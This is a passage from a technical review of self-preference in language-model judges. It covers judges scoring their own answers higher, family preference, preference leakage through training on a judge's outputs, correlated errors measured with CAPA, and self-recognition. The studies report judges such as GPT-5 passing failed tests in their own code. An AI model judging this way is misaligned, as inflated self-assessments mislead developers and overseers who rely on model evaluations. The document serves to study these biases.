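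The average bias was about half as large when the judges ranked conversations instead of single answers. The researchers took 200 teaching cases and had each of the eight models play the doctor, while a Mistral model played the patient. The judges ranked the conversations after two, four, six and eight turns, and the average bias was 0.57, 0.53, 0.62 and 0.61 places, with no clear trend. Most of the drop from single answers came from the two GPT judges, whose bias fell below one place. The study doesn't establish why the bias fell, but one possible reason is that the same patient model wrote half the turns in every conversation, so less of the text was the judge's own.

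Qwen 3.5 122B is a useful check because the quality of its conversations changed while the judge stayed the same. The panel ranked it first of the eight after two turns and last after eight turns. Its own-answer win rate fell from 73% to 30%, but its rank bias stayed positive throughout, at 0.62 places after two turns and 0.41 after eight.

Each model wrote one answer per question and each judge ranked it once, so the results don't show how much these figures would vary if someone repeated the study. They also don't distinguish a judge's favour for its own answers from a general preference for the style it writes in.

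### Criteria that a program can check

Pombal and colleagues used two benchmarks where a program determines the correct ruling, so the rulings don't depend on opinion, as they do when doctors can disagree about which answer is best. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems with hidden tests for the code. Each test became one criterion, 5,685 in all, and the judge had to decide from reading the code whether it would pass.

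Twelve models from the Gemma 3, Llama 4, Qwen 3, GPT and Claude 4.5 generations produced answers and judged them. The measure of harmful self-preference was a ratio:

ratio = share of its own failed criteria that the judge passes ÷ average share of unrelated models' failed criteria that it passes

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The denominator leaves out models from the judge's own family so that family preference does not hide self-preference.

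On IFEval, eleven of the twelve judges had a ratio above 1, but the effects were small and the researchers count only two as statistically significant. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, 1.47, but the confidence interval runs from 0.48 to 2.53 because its own answers failed only 32 criteria, of which it wrongly passed 7. Some of the other ratios could not have been large. Gemma 3 4B passed 96% of the criteria that unrelated models had failed, so its ratio would have been only 1.04 even if it had passed all of its own failures.

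The ratios were much larger on LiveCodeBench. Eight of the twelve judges' ratios were clearly above 1, and GPT-5's was 20. The table shows the error rates behind six of the ratios. The last column converts the gap between the two error rates into points on the judge's own pass rate, by multiplying it by the number of tests the judge's code failed and dividing by all 5,685 tests.

| Judge | Tests its code failed | Wrongly passed, own code | Wrongly passed, unrelated models' code | Ratio | Extra points on own pass rate |
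|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 337 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 | +2.1 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 578 | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 | +1.7 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 1,849 | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.2 | +5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 853 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 | +2.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,095 | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 | +7.3 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 953 | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 | −0.2 |

GPT-5's ratio is so high mainly because it missed only 1.9% of the failures in other models' code. It missed 38% of the failures in its own code, but that code failed few tests, so the misses add only about 2 points to its pass rate. Llama 4 Maverick has a far lower ratio because it misses most failures whoever wrote the code. It still gains 7 points, because its own code fails often and there are more failures for it to miss. Ranking judges by this ratio would identify GPT-5 as by far the most biased, although Maverick's bias distorts its own score more.

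### Are a strong model's mistakes harder to spot?

GPT-5 might miss its own failures because they are subtle. A weak model's program may crash at once, while GPT-5's may fail only on one unusual input. The data support the first part of this explanation, that GPT-5's failures are subtle. Pombal and colleagues measured how hard each answer was to judge by how often the twelve judges ruled on it correctly. Of the tests that GPT-5's code failed, 65% belonged to answers that the judges ruled on correctly less than 70% of the time, compared with 19% for Gemma 3 4B.

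They then recalculated the ratios within groups of answers that were about equally hard to judge. If difficulty fully explained the ratios, they would fall to about 1. GPT-5's ratio fell to 14 or 15 in the two hardest groups and to 7 in the next, and in the easiest group it passed none of its own failed answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio stayed between 1.3 and 2.8. The result for gpt-oss-120B is less clear, because its overall ratio of 6.0 dropped to 1.1 in the hardest group and 2.0 in the next, neither reliably above 1.

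A stricter check compares GPT-5 with one other strong model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. On these tests, GPT-5's ratio was 7 against gpt-oss-120B, 5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12 against Qwen 3 235B. Each comparison uses 209 to 247 tests, and the intervals are wide, but all three lower bounds are about 3 or higher. Difficulty therefore explains a good part of the ratio of 20, but a large bias remains. This bias isn't necessarily favouritism, because GPT-5 may repeat as a judge the error it made when it wrote the code.

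Self-preference also depends on the judging format. On IFEval, where nine open-weight models judged in every format, pairwise comparison produced much more self-preference than rubrics or direct scoring, which were about level. The researchers suggest that a judge can identify its own answer more easily when it appears next to another model's.

### Ten points on a medical benchmark

The medical benchmark HealthBench has no program to supply correct rulings, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges, one large model from each family, as the reference. They calculated the difference between each judge's score for a model and the reference score, then subtracted that judge's average difference across all twelve models to correct for its general leniency.

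On a 100-point scale, Gemma 3 4B scored its own answers 10.9 points too high and GPT-5 scored its own 4.6 points too high, the two largest errors among the twelve judges. The other ten ranged from −2.1 (Gemma 3 12B) to +2.6 (Llama 4 Scout), and five of them scored their own answers too low. The median for all twelve was about half a point too high.

Gemma 3 4B is a weak judge, so some of the 10.9 extra points it gave itself could be noise that pulls low scores upwards. But the reference scored the two Llama models even lower, so noise would have lifted them at least as much, and Gemma gave them only 1.6 and 0.5 extra points. Gemma 3 4B also received 3 to 5 extra points from the Llama judges and the two smaller Qwen judges. The reference put GPT-5 about 23 points ahead of Gemma 3 4B, but Gemma's own scores put the two level.

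GPT-5's 4.6-point bonus to its own answers would not have changed which model ranked first, because GPT-5 led the next model by 8 points in the reference scores. Four lower-ranked models were within 3.5 points of one another, and a bonus of that size would have changed their order.

The reference probably makes some of these figures too low, because every judge's family has a vote in it. Leaving out the judge's own family raised GPT-5's ratio of wrongly favourable rulings on HealthBench from 1.54 to 1.67, and gpt-oss-120B's from 1.00 to 1.26.

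Self-preference also varied with the type of criterion. It was stronger on criteria about emergency referrals, global health and communication with the patient, and weaker on criteria about following instructions. The estimate for communication was the largest but very uncertain. Self-preference was slightly stronger on criteria that deduct points for a fault than on criteria that award points.

### Judges that mark themselves down

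Yang and colleagues used pairs of equally good answers and found that the direction of the bias varied even more between judges. Scores ranged from +0.31 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The next highest were DeepSeek-V3.2 (+0.23), Gemma 3 12B (+0.18) and Gemma 3 27B (+0.15). Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B and Llama 3.3 70B both scored −0.15.

Some of the 20 judges were too inaccurate for their bias figures to mean much. The researchers gave each judge 100 pairs in which one answer was clearly better, by at least 2.5 points out of ten. Seven judges picked the better answer less than 80% of the time, and four of those did little better than chance. One of the four, Llama 3.2 3B, has a bias of almost exactly zero, but this is not evidence of fairness. It chose its own answer in both orders in fewer than 1% of pairs, and other models' answers in both orders in fewer than 1%, as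 a judge would if it chose by position. Two of the other three, Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, normally reason at length before they answer, but the prompt allowed them only a single letter.

Of the thirteen competent judges, six favoured their own answers by more than 0.08, four marked them down by more than 0.08, and three were close to neutral. Their average bias is only +0.03 because the opposing biases largely cancel out, but the judge at each extreme is strongly biased. Judges that wrote better answers were neither more nor less fair than the rest.

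These results depend on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose scores determined which answers counted as equally good. The two models' scores agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.66. Three human experts sorted 1,000 of the answers into groups of equal quality and agreed with the models on 80% of pairs, in a sample chosen to include close calls. Some of the pairs treated as equal were therefore unequal, but the largest biases in each direction look reliable. When the researchers varied the permitted gap in quality from 0 to 0.75 points, LongCat's bias stayed between +0.27 and +0.34 and Claude's between −0.20 and −0.23.

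A judge can favour itself on one task and not on another, so it is unsafe to assume that a result from one kind of question holds for another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked its own answers down in these open-ended comparisons. Pombal and colleagues found that the same model was neutral on IFEval, gave itself 1.5 extra points on HealthBench and was 1.8 times as likely to miss a failure in its own code. Gemma 3 12B favoured its own answers to general questions but marked them down on HealthBench.

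### Two judges in six languages

Most of this evidence is in English. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, collected pairs of answers in English and six other languages, from French to Yoruba, and had people choose the better answer on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Two of the judges had also written some of the answers in the six other languages. For each, the researchers calculated how much more often it preferred its own answers than people did, then subtracted the same figure for six control judges from other families judging the same answers. The human verdicts are part of both figures and largely cancel, leaving a fixed-answer comparison between the judge and the controls.

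GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B disfavoured its own by 3.2 points, and Yang and colleagues also found a negative result for it. But Roytburg and colleagues found that it had one of the largest self-preference surpluses on factual questions with a known answer.

The difference between the two judges may have little to do with authorship. GPT-4o-mini wrote the longest answers of the five candidates in all six languages, and it favoured long answers more strongly than any of the other eleven judges in the study. Llama 3.3 70B favoured long answers nearly as strongly, but its own answers were much shorter than GPT-4o-mini's. A preference for length alone would have pushed both results in the direction Mikhailov and colleagues observed.

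### Comparing the sizes

This section's figures are given as ranks, ratios, points and percentages of comparisons, and many of them can't be compared directly. The pairwise figures can be roughly compared with each other and with the ranking of medical answers, because a ranking is a set of pairwise comparisons. Judges that ranked their own answers 3.4 on average instead of 4.5 were placing them above 65% of rivals instead of 50%, a gain of 15 percentage points. That is larger than GPT-4o-mini's 10 points and about half of LongCat's 31.

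Differences in design still limit such comparisons. Yang and colleagues counted a choice only if the judge made it with the answers shown in both orders, and Roytburg and colleagues calculated their surplus only from questions on which the judge's own answer was worse. The figures show that a bias of 10 to 30 points occurs in several settings, but they can't be used to rank judges from different studies.

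Score shifts are more directly useful because readers can compare them with the gap between two candidates' scores on the same benchmark. The ratios are the hardest to use, as the results for GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick show, and only make sense alongside the underlying error rates.

| Measurement | Unit | Size | Can be compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, single answers | places in a ranking of eight | +0.32 to +2.94, average +1.22 | the conversations in the next row; pairwise figures, once converted (+15 points on average) |
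| The same study, conversations | places in a ranking of eight | average +0.53 to +0.62 | the single answers in the row above |
| Yang and colleagues | percentage points, equally good pairs | −23 to +31 | other pairwise figures, roughly |
| Mikhailov and colleagues | percentage points, all pairs | −3.2 and +10.0 | other pairwise figures, roughly |
| Roytburg and colleagues, selected results | percentage points, own answer worse | −18 to +23 | other pairwise figures, roughly |
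| Pombal and colleagues, IFEval | ratio of error rates | 0.98 to 1.47 | judges with similar error rates on other models' answers |
| The same study, LiveCodeBench | ratio of error rates | 0.83 to 20.2 | judges with similar error rates; better converted into points on the pass rate (−0.6 to +7.3) |
| The same study, HealthBench | points out of 100 | −2.1 to +10.9 | gaps between candidates' HealthBench scores |

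## Favour towards relatives: family, training data and similar errors

The simplest precaution against self-preference is to choose a judge that has no answers of its own in the comparison. That precaution fails if the judge also favours models related to it. Suppose Cedar now only judges, and three of the candidates resemble it:

- Cedar Mini is a smaller model from Cedar's own developer.
- Hazel comes from another company, which trained it on answers that Cedar wrote.
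- Rowan's developer never used Cedar, but Rowan gets many of the same questions wrong.

If Cedar gave Cedar Mini extra credit, that would be family preference, and extra credit for Hazel would be preference leakage. Rowan might gain only because Cedar misses mistakes that it would also make. One candidate can benefit in all three ways. Cedar Mini may well have learned from Cedar's text and share its mistakes, so a measurement of family preference usually includes some of the other two effects.

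### Four families judging one another

*Who Judges Matters* has the cleanest design for measuring family preference. It used four open-weight model families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family supplied one answer to each of 194 open-ended English prompts, giving six pairs per prompt. A judge from each family compared every pair in both orders, giving 9,312 judgments in total. No judge compared its own text. If a judge's verdict changed with the order, each answer received half a win.

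The support that a judge gives a candidate family is the average share of wins it awards that family. Every comparison hands out exactly one win, so a judge's support for the four candidates always averages 0.5. The support splits into parts:

P(j, c) = 0.5 + b(c) + γ(j, c)

Here j is the judge's family and c is the candidate's. The term b(c) is the candidate's strength as rated by all four judges together, and γ(j, c) is the amount judge j adds or subtracts for that candidate. Family preference is γ(f, f), the extra that family f's judge gives its own family.

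An obvious way to look for it is to ask whether a judge supports its own family more than it supports the other three candidates. In a table with one row per judge and one column per candidate, this compares cells within a row. The alternative is to stay within a column and ask whether a candidate gets more support from its own family's judge than from the other three judges. The two comparisons work out as follows:

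- row comparison = (4/3) × [b(f) + γ(f, f)]
- column comparison = (4/3) × γ(f, f)

The row comparison includes b(f), so a strong family looks biased even if its judge is fair. In the column comparison b(f) cancels, as quality always does when the answer is held fixed. The factor of 4/3 arises because the γ terms in each row and column sum to zero, so favour towards one family is counted again as lower support elsewhere.

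| Family | Strength as a candidate | Support from its own judge | Support from the other three judges | Row comparison, points | Column comparison, points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +0.190 | 0.620 | 0.544 | +16.0 | +7.6 (5.0 to 10.2) |
| Llama | +0.052 | 0.542 | 0.509 | +5.6 | +3.4 (0.7 to 6.0) |
| Gemma | −0.060 | 0.543 | 0.459 | +5.7 | +8.4 (5.6 to 11.1) |
| Yi | −0.182 | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.4 | +7.6 (5.0 to 10.3) |

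Qwen would look heavily biased and Yi unbiased under the row comparison, although the column comparison gives both a lift of 7.6 points. Across the four families, the correlation with strength as a candidate is 0.95 for the row comparison and −0.24 for the column comparison.

The average lift is 6.7 points (5.3 to 8.4). Only about 5 of those points are extra support from a family's own judge. The rest comes from the other three judges, which give the family slightly less than an even share because they favour their own relatives.

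The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The researchers repeated the analysis in 72 variants, changing the treatment of ties, the source of the prompts and the size of the judges. The average lift was positive in every variant but ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Leaving out the Qwen judge reduced the main estimate from 6.7 to 3.7 points.

A rerun with the four smaller judges, at full numerical precision, gave an average of 6.6 points, but it may not measure the same thing. The main result used the larger model in each family as the judge. If those judges were not grading their own text, the smaller models must have written the answers. The rerun used the same answers, so the smaller judges would then have been grading their own work.

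### How much 6.7 points matters

On AlpacaEval 2.0, a public leaderboard that ranks models by their win rate under a model judge, the median gap between neighbours in the top ten was 1.09 points in May 2026. A lift of 6.7 points is larger than eight of the nine gaps. The researchers compare these figures only for scale, because their lift and the leaderboard's win rate measure different things. The favour would also change the ranking only if some neighbours were related to the judge and others were not.

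They also tested how much the choice of judges changes individual results. A panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates disagreed with the combined verdict of all four judges in 18.5% of comparisons. Some of that difference is not due to favouritism, since removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of results.

### Merit that only a relative can see

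A column comparison controls for quality that all judges recognise, but not for quality that only the family's own judge recognises, as with the proof in the earlier example that only Cedar could follow.

*Who Judges Matters* tried to separate family preference from answer quality by collecting human verdicts. Three people with graduate training in language processing compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. The study excluded one of the three people under criteria set in advance. The other two agreed on 266 pairs, and 248 of these had usable verdicts from all four model judges. On those pairs, the log-odds of a judge supporting an answer were 0.370 higher when the answer came from the judge's own model family, which multiplies the odds by about 1.4. With the human verdict added to the regression, the figure was 0.382, so quality as people judged it did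 not explain the effect.

But this result was almost inevitable, because each pair has a single human verdict, which is the same for all four judges and so cannot explain why one judge supports a candidate more than the others do. A sharper test would check which side people take on the pairs where a family's own judge disagrees with the other three. The lift would be favouritism if people usually sided with the three, and partly better judgment if they usually sided with the family's own judge.

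### Family preference in newer judges

The four families in that study date from 2024. Several studies of newer judges report a "same family" figure, but some of them measure self-preference instead.

In *CAREBench*, Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to 500 prompts that carry a risk to children, such as a request for help in winning a child's trust online. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 scored each answer for risk from 1 to 5, and a score of 1.7 or more counted as unacceptable. In a regression that adjusted for how strict each judge was and how often each candidate model failed, the odds that a judge would find an answer unacceptable were 0.70 times as high when the answer came from its own family. A judge that rejected 30% of answers from other families would therefore reject about 23% of comparable answers from its own. The candidates' ranking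 stayed the same after the adjustment.

In that regression, however, the only candidates from the judges' families were the judges themselves. The analysis covers 7,489 of the 7,500 possible verdicts (five candidates, 500 prompts and three judges), so it includes nearly all the judges' verdicts on their own answers. The leniency is therefore further evidence of self-preference in 2026 models, but it doesn't show how these judges would treat other models from their own families.

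*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found no consistent advantage for a judge's family, but here too the relative was apparently the judge's own model. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 graded agents that explain what small parts of a neural network do. Gemini scored the GPT-5.4 agent's descriptions at 0.58, while GPT-5.4 scored them at only 0.48. But on a second measure, each judge gave the agent built on its own model 5 or 6 points more than the other judge did.

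*The Judge Is Not Impartial* used two judges from each of four developers, so every judge had a sibling. Judges ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. The bias was 1.22 places for a judge's own answers alone. The researchers caution that the family figure includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, so it cannot separate family preference from self-preference.

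If judges had favoured only their own answers and treated their siblings' answers like any others, the family average should have been about 0.6 places, roughly half the self-preference figure of 1.22. The family average was 1.27, so judges must also have raised their siblings' answers by more than a place, provided that the average gives a family's two judges equal weight. Family preference may therefore be nearly as strong as self-preference in these recent models. However, siblings may also agree because they have the same medical knowledge and make the same errors. With only two models per family, the average could also depend heavily on one or two developers.

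Other results are weaker or point the other way. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used the column comparison for its judges. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge gave its own family a win rate 2.8 points lower than the other judges did, and the researchers describe the biases in their data as small. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) examined judges that accept images as well as text. Among four Qwen-based models, the judge favoured its relative in 9 of the 12 possible pairings. Twelve coin tosses would produce at least nine heads about 7% of the time, so this is only suggestive. The older model LLaVA-1.5 also tended to favour its successors, which inherited much of its training process.

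Family preference is therefore common, but judges do not always favour models from their own developer. Llama has the smallest lift in the four-family study, and Spiliopoulou and colleagues found none in their Llama judges.

### Models trained on the judge's text

Developers often train a model on answers written by a stronger one, because these cost much less than human-written ones. The student can pick up its teacher's style and formatting along with its knowledge. If the teacher later serves as the judge, it may give higher scores to answers with that style and formatting. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, named this problem after data leakage, in which test questions end up in a model's training data.

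Leakage doesn't require the teacher and the judge to be the same model. Li and colleagues distinguish three kinds of relatedness between them:

- **Same model.** The judge wrote the training data itself.
- **Inheritance.** One of the two models is a further-trained version of the other, or learned from the other's output.
- **Same family.** Both belong to one model family, such as two versions of GPT.

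In the main experiment, the researchers used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B as teachers. Each teacher answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B as students on each teacher's answers. They started from versions not yet trained to follow instructions, to avoid habits picked up from other teachers. They then paired students of different teachers and had the teachers judge which student answered better.

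The leakage score measures how far two teachers disagree about the same pair of students. On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student a win rate of 55.1%, while Gemini gave that student 36.8%. The midpoint is 45.95%, and GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above it. Gemini gave its own student 63.2% and GPT-4o gave that student 44.9%, so Gemini's figure is 16.9% above the midpoint of 54.05%. The leakage score is the average of the two:

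leakage score = ½ × [(55.1 − 45.95)/45.95 + (63.2 − 54.05)/54.05] = 18.4%

When the students are evenly matched, the score is close to the simple difference between the two judges' verdicts, which is 18.3 points here. Each teacher picked its own student as the winner. The next table shows scores averaged over AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 questions, and Arena-Hard, which has 500 harder ones. Li and colleagues added the pairs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a later experiment.

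| The two teachers, which also judge | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −3.5% | 0.9% |

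Judges with scores near zero may still be biased. The score is built on disagreement between judges, so if GPT-4o and Llama prefer the same kind of answer, they will agree about each other's students and the score will miss their shared preference. Comparing each judge with human verdicts on 100 of the questions suggests that Gemini favoured its students most and Llama least. The size of the effect also depends on the prompt. Rewording the judging instructions raised the score for GPT-4o and Gemini on Arena-Hard from 28.7% to 38.7%.

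### How leakage fades with distance

Li and colleagues then tested less direct links between teacher and judge, using GPT-4o, Gemini and Mistral students. To test inheritance, they trained one Mistral model on the judge's answers, had it write a new set of training data, and trained a second Mistral model on that set. The second student was not trained on the judge's own text, yet the score was 19.3% when both sets used the same prompts and 22.3% when they used different ones, compared with 23.6% for the original, direct link.

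The effect was weaker when the judge and the teacher only shared a model family. The score was 8.9% when GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and 2.8% when the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro judged them. The researchers attribute the drop to differences in design and training data. But the older models are also weaker judges, and noisier verdicts lower the score by pulling win rates towards 50%.

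The score also depends on how the student was trained. The 23.6% comes from students trained to imitate the teacher's answers. When the student learned instead from the teacher's choices of the better of two answers, the score was 5.2%. When the student only saw four of the teacher's answers as examples in its prompt, there was no leakage (−2.7%). Mixing the teacher's answers with other training data reduced the score roughly in proportion, with no threshold below which the leakage disappeared. Leakage also occurred in Chinese, where the score with Qwen3 8B as the student was 32.1%, compared with 25.7% in English.

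Much of the leakage appears to come from style. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, with accuracies between 30% and 53% where guessing would give 50%. A small classifier trained for the purpose told the three teachers' students apart with 82% accuracy, so the answers do differ recognisably by teacher. In another test, a separate model rewrote the answers to remove one feature at a time. Removing style cut the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing format cut it to 9.8%. For Llama and Gemini, either change reduced the score only from 18.8% to about 14.5%. Leakage was smallest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and larger on writing and programming.

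There is little evidence from real leaderboards. GPT-4 is the judge on AlpacaEval 2.0, where three Vicuna models trained on GPT output ranked an average of 1.33 places higher than on LMArena, where people vote. GPT-4 itself ranked one place higher. Three old models are too few to show that training data caused the difference, and few developers publish enough about their training data for anyone to run a larger check. This lack of information also makes leakage harder to guard against than family preference, because a model's name usually reveals its developer but not which models' output it was trained on.

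### Models that make the same mistakes

A judge that shares a candidate's mistake will pass it, as in the Moon example, and it will also reject right answers that contradict its own beliefs. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied the simplest case, in which the judge answers multiple-choice questions itself and marks a candidate right whenever the two agree. The error in the candidate's score is then:

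judge's score − true score = wrong answers shared with the judge − right answers the judge rejects

In an invented example, a judge knows the answers to 70 of 100 questions and marks two candidates on them. One candidate makes many of the same mistakes as the judge, and the other mostly makes different ones.

| | Similar candidate | Different candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers (true score) | 60 | 65 |
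| Right answers the judge accepts | 55 | 53 |
| Right answers the judge rejects | 5 | 12 |
| Wrong answers shared with the judge | 20 | 8 |
| Judge's score | 75 | 61 |

The similar candidate is worse by 5 points, but the judge puts it 14 points ahead.

Real models give the same wrong answer much more often than chance would predict. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard whose questions have three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. As the formula predicts, judges overrated candidates less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. They especially overrated some candidates from their own company.

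### Measuring similarity with CAPA

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so plain agreement is a poor measure of how alike they are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that corrects for this, called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement):

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

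Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option when each samples its answer from the probabilities it assigns. Chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. A CAPA of zero means the models are no more alike than their accuracy predicts, and values near 1 mean they answer almost identically.

An example from the paper has two questions with two options each. On the first question, one model assigns the options probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the other assigns them 70% and 30%. Their observed agreement is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. On the second question, the models assign 80% and 20%, and 60% and 40%, so their agreement is 0.56. The average agreement over the two questions is 0.61.

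The first option is correct on the first question and the second option on the second, so both models make the same mistake once. Each model gives the correct option an average probability of 55%. Two unrelated models with that average would both be right with probability 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025 and both wrong with probability 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025. Each question has only one wrong option, so models that are both wrong also agree, and chance agreement is 0.3025 + 0.2025 = 0.505. CAPA is therefore (0.61 − 0.505) ÷ (1 − 0.505), or 0.21. With more options, the calculation divides the probability that both are wrong by the number of wrong options.

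### Nine judges without reference answers

Goel and colleagues then tested whether judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. They took 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark, that make sense without the options. Thirty-nine models answered each question twice, once by choosing an option and once in their own words. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to calculate each model's accuracy and its CAPA with each judge. Nine judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral series then marked the free-text answers right or wrong. The judges saw neither the options nor a reference answer, so they had to rely on their own knowledge.

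Every judge tended to give higher scores to candidates more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of that correlation reflects ability, because better candidates are also more similar to a capable judge. When the researchers controlled for multiple-choice accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 (Llama 3.3 70B) and 0.65 (Llama 3.1 8B and both Gemma judges), but all nine remained statistically significant.

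In one case, this favour reversed the ranking of two models. Qwen2.5-72B, acting as judge, passed 71% of the answers by its small relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those by Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B was right 51% of the time. The judge also passed many wrong answers from both models.

Multiple-choice accuracy is an imperfect measure here. When Goel and colleagues had five judges who could see the correct options mark the free-text answers, the instruction-trained Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models did particularly well relative to their multiple-choice scores. The small Qwen model may therefore have deserved more than 41%, and some of the correlation that remains after the adjustment may come from judges rightly crediting good answers. Goel and colleagues also note that they have shown only a correlation, since nobody yet knows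 how to make a model less similar to a judge without making it worse.

Because these nine judges saw no reference answers, the result may not hold for judges that do.

A newer study, *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), supports the link with a stricter test. The researchers examined 18 models from six families and counted how often each pair failed the same questions beyond what difficulty explains. Two models that each fail 10% of questions at a certain level of difficulty, for example, should both fail only 1% of them by chance. The researchers' index gives more weight to joint failures on easy questions, which are least likely to happen by chance. Pairs that scored higher on the index also showed more over-endorsement, a judge's tendency to pass the other model's wrong answers. The correlation was 0.51 on a separate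 set of MMLU-Pro questions and 0.44 on a mathematics benchmark. The researchers measured similarity on one set of questions and bias on others, so the same few shared mistakes cannot have produced both.

### Similar errors across developers

Models from different developers can make similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models of about the same ability from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes.

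In Kim and colleagues' HELM data, the rate of shared wrong answers was 2.2 points higher when two models came from the same company. It was about 13 points higher when both models' accuracy rose by one standard deviation. Company mattered more on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where a shared company added 6.6 points and a shared architecture another 7.6, compared with about 5 for accuracy. A strong judge may therefore overlook the mistakes of strong models in general, including models from its developer's competitors.

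Some similarities also cannot be predicted from public information. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

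## Why judges favour familiar text: recognition, likelihood and names

A judge that shares a candidate's mistakes will pass them, but this cannot explain why some judges prefer their own answers to others that are equally good. Researchers have proposed three further explanations:

- **Recognition.** The judge can tell that it wrote the text, and favours the text for that reason.
- **Likelihood.** The judge rewards text that it finds probable, and its own text is usually more probable to it than anyone else's.
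- **Names.** The judge reacts to an author's name, which may stand beside the text or in its filename.

Suppose Cedar favours its own answers and an experimenter wants to know why. The explanations predict different results for four tests:

| Test | If recognition is the cause | If likelihood is the cause | If names are the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide all names | favour remains | favour remains | favour disappears |
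| Let another model paraphrase Cedar's answers | favour shrinks | favour shrinks | favour remains while the name is visible |
| Put Cedar's name on a rival's answer | rival gains only if the label overrides what Cedar can tell from the text | no change | rival gains |
| Compare Cedar's answer with a rival's that Cedar finds equally likely | favour remains | favour disappears | favour goes to whichever answer carries Cedar's name |

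Paraphrasing and hiding names are the easiest tests to run, but even together they cannot separate recognition from likelihood, which is one reason the question is still open.

### Does the judge recognise its own writing?

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) started this line of research with *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 2 model summarise 2,000 news articles from two datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. Each model then saw one of its own summaries next to one by another model or a person. It had to choose the better summary in one prompt and identify its own in another. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries from human ones but not from those of other models.

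In the main experiment, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries, using pairs from 500 articles, and accuracy rose above 90%. Although they had not trained the models to prefer anything, the versions that were better at identifying their own summaries also preferred them more strongly, in a roughly linear relationship. The effect of training on one dataset carried over to the other.

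Self-preference could instead explain self-recognition, if the models identified their own summaries by their higher quality. The researchers therefore compared summaries written before and after the training. Judges gave the new ones an average preference of 0.46, slightly below an even split, so the training had not made the summaries better. The researchers also trained copies of the models on unrelated tasks, such as choosing the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one. These copies showed the same relationship between self-recognition and self-preference.

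This last result is weaker support than it may seem. If training on vowel counts moves recognition and preference together, something other than knowledge of authorship may be changing both. One possible cause is confidence, because the models' probabilities became more extreme after training. If a model already leans slightly towards its own summary on both questions, more extreme probabilities will raise both scores.

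Panickssery and colleagues describe their results as initial evidence for a causal link and list the gaps in that evidence. They had no independent measure of the summaries' quality. They suggested a more direct test, paraphrasing the summaries until a model no longer recognised them, but did not run it.

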